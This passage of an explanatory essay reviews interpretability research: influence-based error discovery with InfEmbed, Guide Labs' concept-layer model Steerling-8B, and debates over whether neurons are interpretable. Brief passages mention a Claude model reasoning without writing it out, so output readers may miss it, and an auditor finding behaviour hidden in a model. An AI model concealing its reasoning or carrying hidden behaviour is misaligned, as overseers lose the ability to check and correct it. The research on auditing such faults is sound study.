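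On SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial images with planted weaknesses, InfEmbed found 91% of the weaknesses, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, the best earlier method. But InfEmbed's false discovery rate was also higher, at 0.15 compared with PlaneSpot's 0.07. Wang and colleagues described the results as an improvement and did not discuss the false discoveries. An engineer who has to investigate every group might prefer PlaneSpot.

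They then tried InfEmbed on more realistic models. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they examined a network with about 70% accuracy. InfEmbed-Rule found 25 groups containing 954 images, on which the network's accuracy was 34.9%. One group consisted mostly of sidewinders that the network misclassified as horned vipers, another kind of snake. Another group mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. All its strongest opponents contained a clock hand, which the network apparently confuses with a thin snake. In a third group, the network labelled wedding gowns as grooms, and the opponents were photographs labelled "groom" that also showed a gown.

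These are the most striking examples in the paper, but they have two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues looked for the opponents among the test images instead of the training images, reasoning that the two sets are alike. The clock hands therefore suggest what confused the network but don't identify the training photographs responsible. The groups also cover few of the errors. The paper's main text mentions 5,000 test images, but its appendix describes 50 for each of 1,000 classes, or 50,000. The larger figure fits the size of the groups better, and would mean that they contain about 620 of roughly 15,000 errors, or 4%.

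Coverage was much better on AG News, a set of news stories in four categories. The model made 475 errors on 7,600 test stories, and nine groups accounted for 92% of them. One group consisted of 45 business stories that the model had classed as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. Another had 139 stories, mostly labelled science and technology but classed as business. They included reports on Intel's profits and Google's new search tool, and Wang and colleagues suggested that the labels might be wrong.

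An engineer could have found much of this by counting true labels against predicted ones. Based on the paper's percentages, the model classed about 49 business stories as world news and about 143 science stories as business, so the two groups nearly match these counts. Influence would add more by identifying the training stories responsible, but the paper gives no opponents for this case.

The bone-age experiment came closest to a real test of tracing errors to their source, because Wang and colleagues introduced the cause themselves. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training x-ray from the mid-puberty group, one of five age groups. The network could learn to rely on the mark, which was missing from the test images. For each of the three marks, the worst group that InfEmbed-Rule found consisted mainly of mid-puberty x-rays, and about 80% of that group's top 50 opponents were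 training images with the mark.

This is encouraging, but every mid-puberty training image had the mark and no other image did, so the 80% figure doesn't show whether the method detected the mark or only the age group. Wang and colleagues could have distinguished the two by marking only half of the mid-puberty images.

They acknowledged that InfEmbed can find a type of error only if the test data contain it, so a hospital that tests a fracture detector on its own x-rays may learn nothing about how it will fail elsewhere. They also acknowledged that a person still has to work out what the opponents have in common, which can be hard. In a small study of COVID-19 x-rays, Wang and colleagues noted that someone without training in radiology might see no difference between the three groups. The researchers themselves had to compare the patients' other diagnoses to make sense of the groups.

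### How far researchers trust influence estimates now

Influence functions are still a standard point of comparison, but recent papers treat their scores as rough estimates with known faults. To save computation in InfEmbed, Wang and colleagues often used gradients from only part of a network, such as the top two layers of the AG News model. Schioppa and colleagues had warned that this can give incorrect results, because influence calculated from a few layers may differ from influence calculated from all of them. They also cautioned that their own faster method still relies on the assumptions behind influence functions, including that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss.

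Real training often breaks those assumptions. Bae, Lin and colleagues pointed out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* that influence functions ignore how the training algorithm reached the model's final parameters and whether training happened in several stages. Both matter for a language model that a company first trains on general text and then adapts. Methods that retrace the training steps handle this better but are hard to apply to large models.

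Another problem is that the Hessian of a large network has no true inverse, because many combinations of the adjustable numbers can change without affecting the loss, which makes some curvatures zero. Kreer, Wu and colleagues avoid the Hessian in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. They sample many slightly different versions of the trained network and estimate influence from how the losses vary across them. They reported the best results so far at predicting what happens when researchers retrain a model. Slides of the same title (2026) listed the limits as models of about 3 billion adjustable numbers and 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of data.

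InfEmbed most needs a comparison with retraining. Wang and colleagues did not remove the slice opponents, retrain the network and count the remaining errors in any of the case studies. The planted errors in dcbench show that the method can find the right group of test examples, but not whether it correctly identifies the training data that caused the errors.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argued in *Concept Influence* that, for language models, influence scores based on a single test example tend to favour training text with similar wording over text with similar meaning. They instead measured influence on a direction inside the model that represents a concept. In their tests, simple approximations based on probes performed about as well as classical influence functions and ran more than ten times faster. The wording problem might affect InfEmbed's opponents less, since they reflect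 a whole group of errors, but the 2023 experiments did not test for it.

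## Guide Labs and the case for building interpretability into training

The evidence that Wang co-founded Guide Labs is thin. Searches found no company page, interview or profile that gives Wang's title or dates there. Y Combinator's listing of active founders named only Adebayo as of June 2026. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, a company essay updated in March 2026, Adebayo (2024) used the title "Co-Founder & CEO", which implies at least one other founder. In February 2026, TechCrunch named Adebayo and Aya Abdelsalam Ismail as the founders. MIT News, in a short summary of TechCrunch's coverage, mentioned only Adebayo, who is an MIT graduate.

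None of this rules Wang out. The heading "active founders" allows for founders who are no longer active, but it isn't evidence that Wang was one of them, or that Wang joined and then left. Guide Labs lists InfEmbed among its team's earlier work, but Adebayo co-wrote that paper, which would be enough to explain the listing. The company's main technical paper, from August 2026, has nine authors, and Wang is not one of them. The arguments below therefore come from Adebayo and the rest of the team, and no public statement shows whether Wang agrees with them.

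Guide Labs published its launch post on 27 March 2024, the year after its founding. In it, the company said that an answer alone is not enough in medicine, lending and drug discovery, because experts also want to know how the model reached it. The company later announced $9.3 million in seed funding, led by the investment firm Initialized Capital.

### The argument against explaining a model afterwards

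Most language models learn by predicting the next word, a task that doesn't reward them for organising what they learn in a way people can follow. Researchers who look for such organisation after training may therefore be looking for something that isn't there. Adebayo compares this to reading tea leaves. Guide Labs changes the training data, architecture and training procedure so that the explanation is part of the model.

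This aim is narrower than Rudin's, which was to build a model that a person can read as a whole. Madsen and colleagues want reliable answers to particular questions, such as which ideas contributed to an output. They say explicitly that they do not claim to make every part of their model understandable.

Much of the company's case goes back to a test that Adebayo and several co-authors described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). If a model computes 3 × *a* + 1 × *b*, a gradient-based explanation gives the weights, 3 and 1, which means that *a* counts three times as much as *b*. If someone replaces the weights with random numbers, the explanation should change too. The researchers tested this on image networks by randomising all the weights, or one layer at a time, and comparing the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they compared a normal network with one trained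 on shuffled labels.

According to the technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the popular methods Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not depend on the model's weights or training data. A doctor using one of these methods could see a convincing outline of a fracture even if the network could no longer detect fractures.

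The test has its own weakness, which is that the result depends on the images and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed this with images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the right object for each network and passed. When an image contains only one object, a map that outlines it will look right whatever the network has learned, which may be why some methods did so badly on the original test.

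The evidence supports a warning about certain methods in certain settings. Guide Labs' funding announcement goes much further and says that, by default, a model's explanations are "entirely unrelated to the model's output". Adebayo's essay is more careful and accepts that these methods can give real insight to someone who knows how the model was trained. InfEmbed, after all, is a post-hoc tool.

Adebayo raises a similar objection to sparse autoencoders, a newer and widely used tool. These are separate networks that split a model's internal activity into many features, each meant to have a single meaning. He cites research showing that partly random autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, and that two autoencoders trained from different random seeds learned different features. This is a more serious problem for the field than the saliency result because researchers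 use sparse autoencoders on current language models.

Madsen and colleagues also argue from the Rashomon set, the set of equally accurate models in which Rudin had hoped to find a readable one. They point out that two of these models can have contradictory explanations for the same input, so even a faithful explanation depends on which model training happened to produce. They propose fixing the list of concepts in advance, which gives every model the same vocabulary, though two models could still use it differently.

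### How the concept layer works

Guide Labs put these ideas into Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion adjustable numbers, which it released in early 2026. An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a score for every possible next token. Steerling has a concept layer between the two. It rewrites the list as a sum of concepts plus a remainder, so every score splits up in the same way:

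score of a token = contributions of the concepts + residual

Suppose the model is completing a discharge note and gives the word "pacemaker" a score of 3.2. The concept "cardiology" might contribute 2.0, "medical devices" 0.8, and the residual 0.4. If the user switches "cardiology" off at this layer, the score falls to 1.2, exactly as the explanation predicts, because the model computes the score by adding these contributions. Rudin's dilemma, that an explanation either replaces the model or misdescribes it, does not apply to this step.

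It still applies to the earlier layers, because the sum does not show how billions of numbers there led to the note being identified as about cardiology. The labels can also mislead, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. A reader would draw the wrong conclusion from that label even though the arithmetic was correct.

The named concepts came from a system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with about 500 million words and phrases, which the team grouped and merged into some 33,000 concepts. Another model then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text. The concepts therefore depend on the output of other models. Steerling was trained to predict these labels as well as the text, with a penalty for relying too heavily on the residual. When the team checked the tags and labels,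 it counted one as successful if it scored at least 2 out of 5 for relevance, meaning the idea was at least minimally present. The team chose this lenient standard so as not to miss minor topics.

Steerling also has about 100,000 concepts that nobody named in advance. One turned out to represent British spelling, and another the word "you" in six languages. Someone has to work out what each of these means after training, much as with the features of a sparse autoencoder, but unlike those features, the concepts are part of Steerling's own computation.

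The model is trained to fill in blanks instead of only predicting the next word. This lets a user blank out one word of a prompt and measure the effect on the output. Many ordinary models are never trained on blanks, so the change in their output may reveal little about the missing word.

### What it costs, and whether it helps

Madsen and colleagues tested the common objection that such constraints must make a model worse. They trained language models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power. The models with the layer were slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale. The concept layer accounts for 4% of Steerling's adjustable numbers, and they calculate that it would account for less than 1% in a model as large as today's leading ones. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with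 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

The scaling runs are better evidence than the benchmark comparison, which mixes the effects of the concept layer and of less training. But the largest model in the study is far smaller than the strongest current systems, and nobody has shown that the loss in performance stays small in models as large as those systems.

Madsen and colleagues also reported that interpretability improved with scale, although one might expect larger models to be harder to understand. Larger models predicted the concept labels more accurately, kept named and unnamed concepts further apart, relied less on the residual, and had concepts that matched their labels more closely. The training procedure directly rewards most of these things, so the result shows that larger models get better at what the team trained them to do, but not whether people understand them better.

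A more practical test is whether someone can use the concepts to fix a mistake. Guide Labs gave Steerling prompts asking for harmful material and changed its concepts while it answered, either by suppressing the harmful ones or by copying in the pattern of concepts behind the sentence "I cannot help with that". Harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%, which the company says was better than training a comparable model on 10,000 corrective examples. But someone has to decide which prompts to apply these changes to, since copying in a refusal would presumably make the model refuse harmless requests too. The company's post doesn't give a figure for harmless requests refused.

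An outside test was less encouraging. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared Steerling with Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model, and concluded that methods that intervene inside a model could not correct its errors, even where its internal representations were nearly perfect. The paper describes Steerling's concepts as medical, although they cover everything from law to computer code, so it may be based on a misunderstanding of part of the system. The finding still matters for both approaches because it suggests that people who can read a concept inside a model may not be able to use it to correct the model's errors.

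### Similar passages and causes

In June 2026 Guide Labs opened Clarity, a chat service based on Steerling, to invited users. Clarity shows the concepts involved beside each answer, and users can turn them up or down. In the company's demonstration, Clarity described a computer scientist as a man until the user suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns". But few users would have guessed that label, and the concept sounds broad enough to affect other things.

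Clarity also shows the passages in the training data that are most similar to each part of an answer. Madsen and colleagues say that the method finds passages the model represents in a similar way, and that they "do not claim training influence". But readers can easily take these passages as the source of the answer, and the company has sometimes encouraged this. Adebayo's essay makes the much stronger claim that users can trace which documents "drove" an output.

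A training passage can resemble the model's output without having influenced it much. If 1,000 training passages say that aspirin thins the blood, the closest match to Steerling's sentence about aspirin may have had almost no effect, because the model would have learned the same thing from the other 999. A passage that did shape the answer, perhaps by teaching the model to sound confident about doses, may look nothing like it. Influence functions are meant to estimate what would change if a passage were missing. In this respect, Clarity is less ambitious than InfEmbed, Wang and Adebayo's earlier joint work. But searching by similarity works across 11 billion passages, and it is useful for finding text that the model has copied.

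### Ordinary networks may be more orderly than they looked

Companies can already use post-hoc tools on their strongest models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses such tools to investigate why its models have misbehaved. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its output may miss more. A concept layer in a different, much smaller model cannot reveal that unwritten reasoning. But Lindsey also reports that the team has moved away from its goal of fully breaking networks down into understandable parts, which lends some support to Guide Labs' doubts.

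Other recent work challenges the company's central premise. Researchers had long believed that most neurons, the individual units of a network, mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example, a neuron in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread such cases. The neuron was apparently responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

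Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also looked at the language model Qwen3-32B. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimated that about 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. These rough figures come from a preliminary check and depend on what counts as one function.

Several researchers were unconvinced by the essay. According to the news website Newsroom America (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since someone could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them produce an answer together.

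Other studies support Cammarata's. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons need no more parts than explanations built from sparse autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron that seemed to cover two topics, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, promoted the word "John" for both. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

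Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether this is useful. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose, but they steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model.

The number of neurons may still be a problem. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Cammarata's essay, reported that only a small share of a model's neurons matter for any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the measurement on 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even if each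 neuron is easy to describe, the full explanation of a single token might become too long to read.

If these findings hold up, they weaken the claim that there is no reason to expect a model to be understandable unless someone trains it to be, but they are consistent with the view that design matters. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%. Nobody had made those improvements to aid interpretability, but they show how much a network's design can affect how readable it is.

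### What would decide between them

Madsen and colleagues' own definition of an interpretable model suggests a fair way to compare neurons with a concept layer. It requires, among other things, that the parts named in an explanation take part in the computation, that the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes those parts, and that the descriptions of the parts are accurate. Neurons meet the first requirement in any network, but it is an open question how well they meet the others compared with a concept layer.

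Researchers could train two language models of the same size on the same data, one with a concept layer and one without, and plant the same fault in both. For example, the training notes from one hospital might always understate the risk of readmission. One group of auditors would use the concept layer and another would use neurons and other post-hoc tools. Each group would try to find the fault, predict the effect of a repair, and make it without making other answers worse. A third group should get the concept layer with its labels shuffled, similar to Adebayo's randomisation test, to check that the labels contribute to the first group's results.

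If the first group did clearly better and kept its lead as the models grew, companies would have a strong reason to accept the extra cost of training. If the second group did equally well, the concept layer would be hard to justify, because every network already has neurons. The passages that Clarity retrieves need a separate test, in which researchers remove them, retrain a small model and see whether its answers change. Madsen and colleagues already have matched models with and without the concept layer from their scaling runs, so a small version of the audit could start with those.
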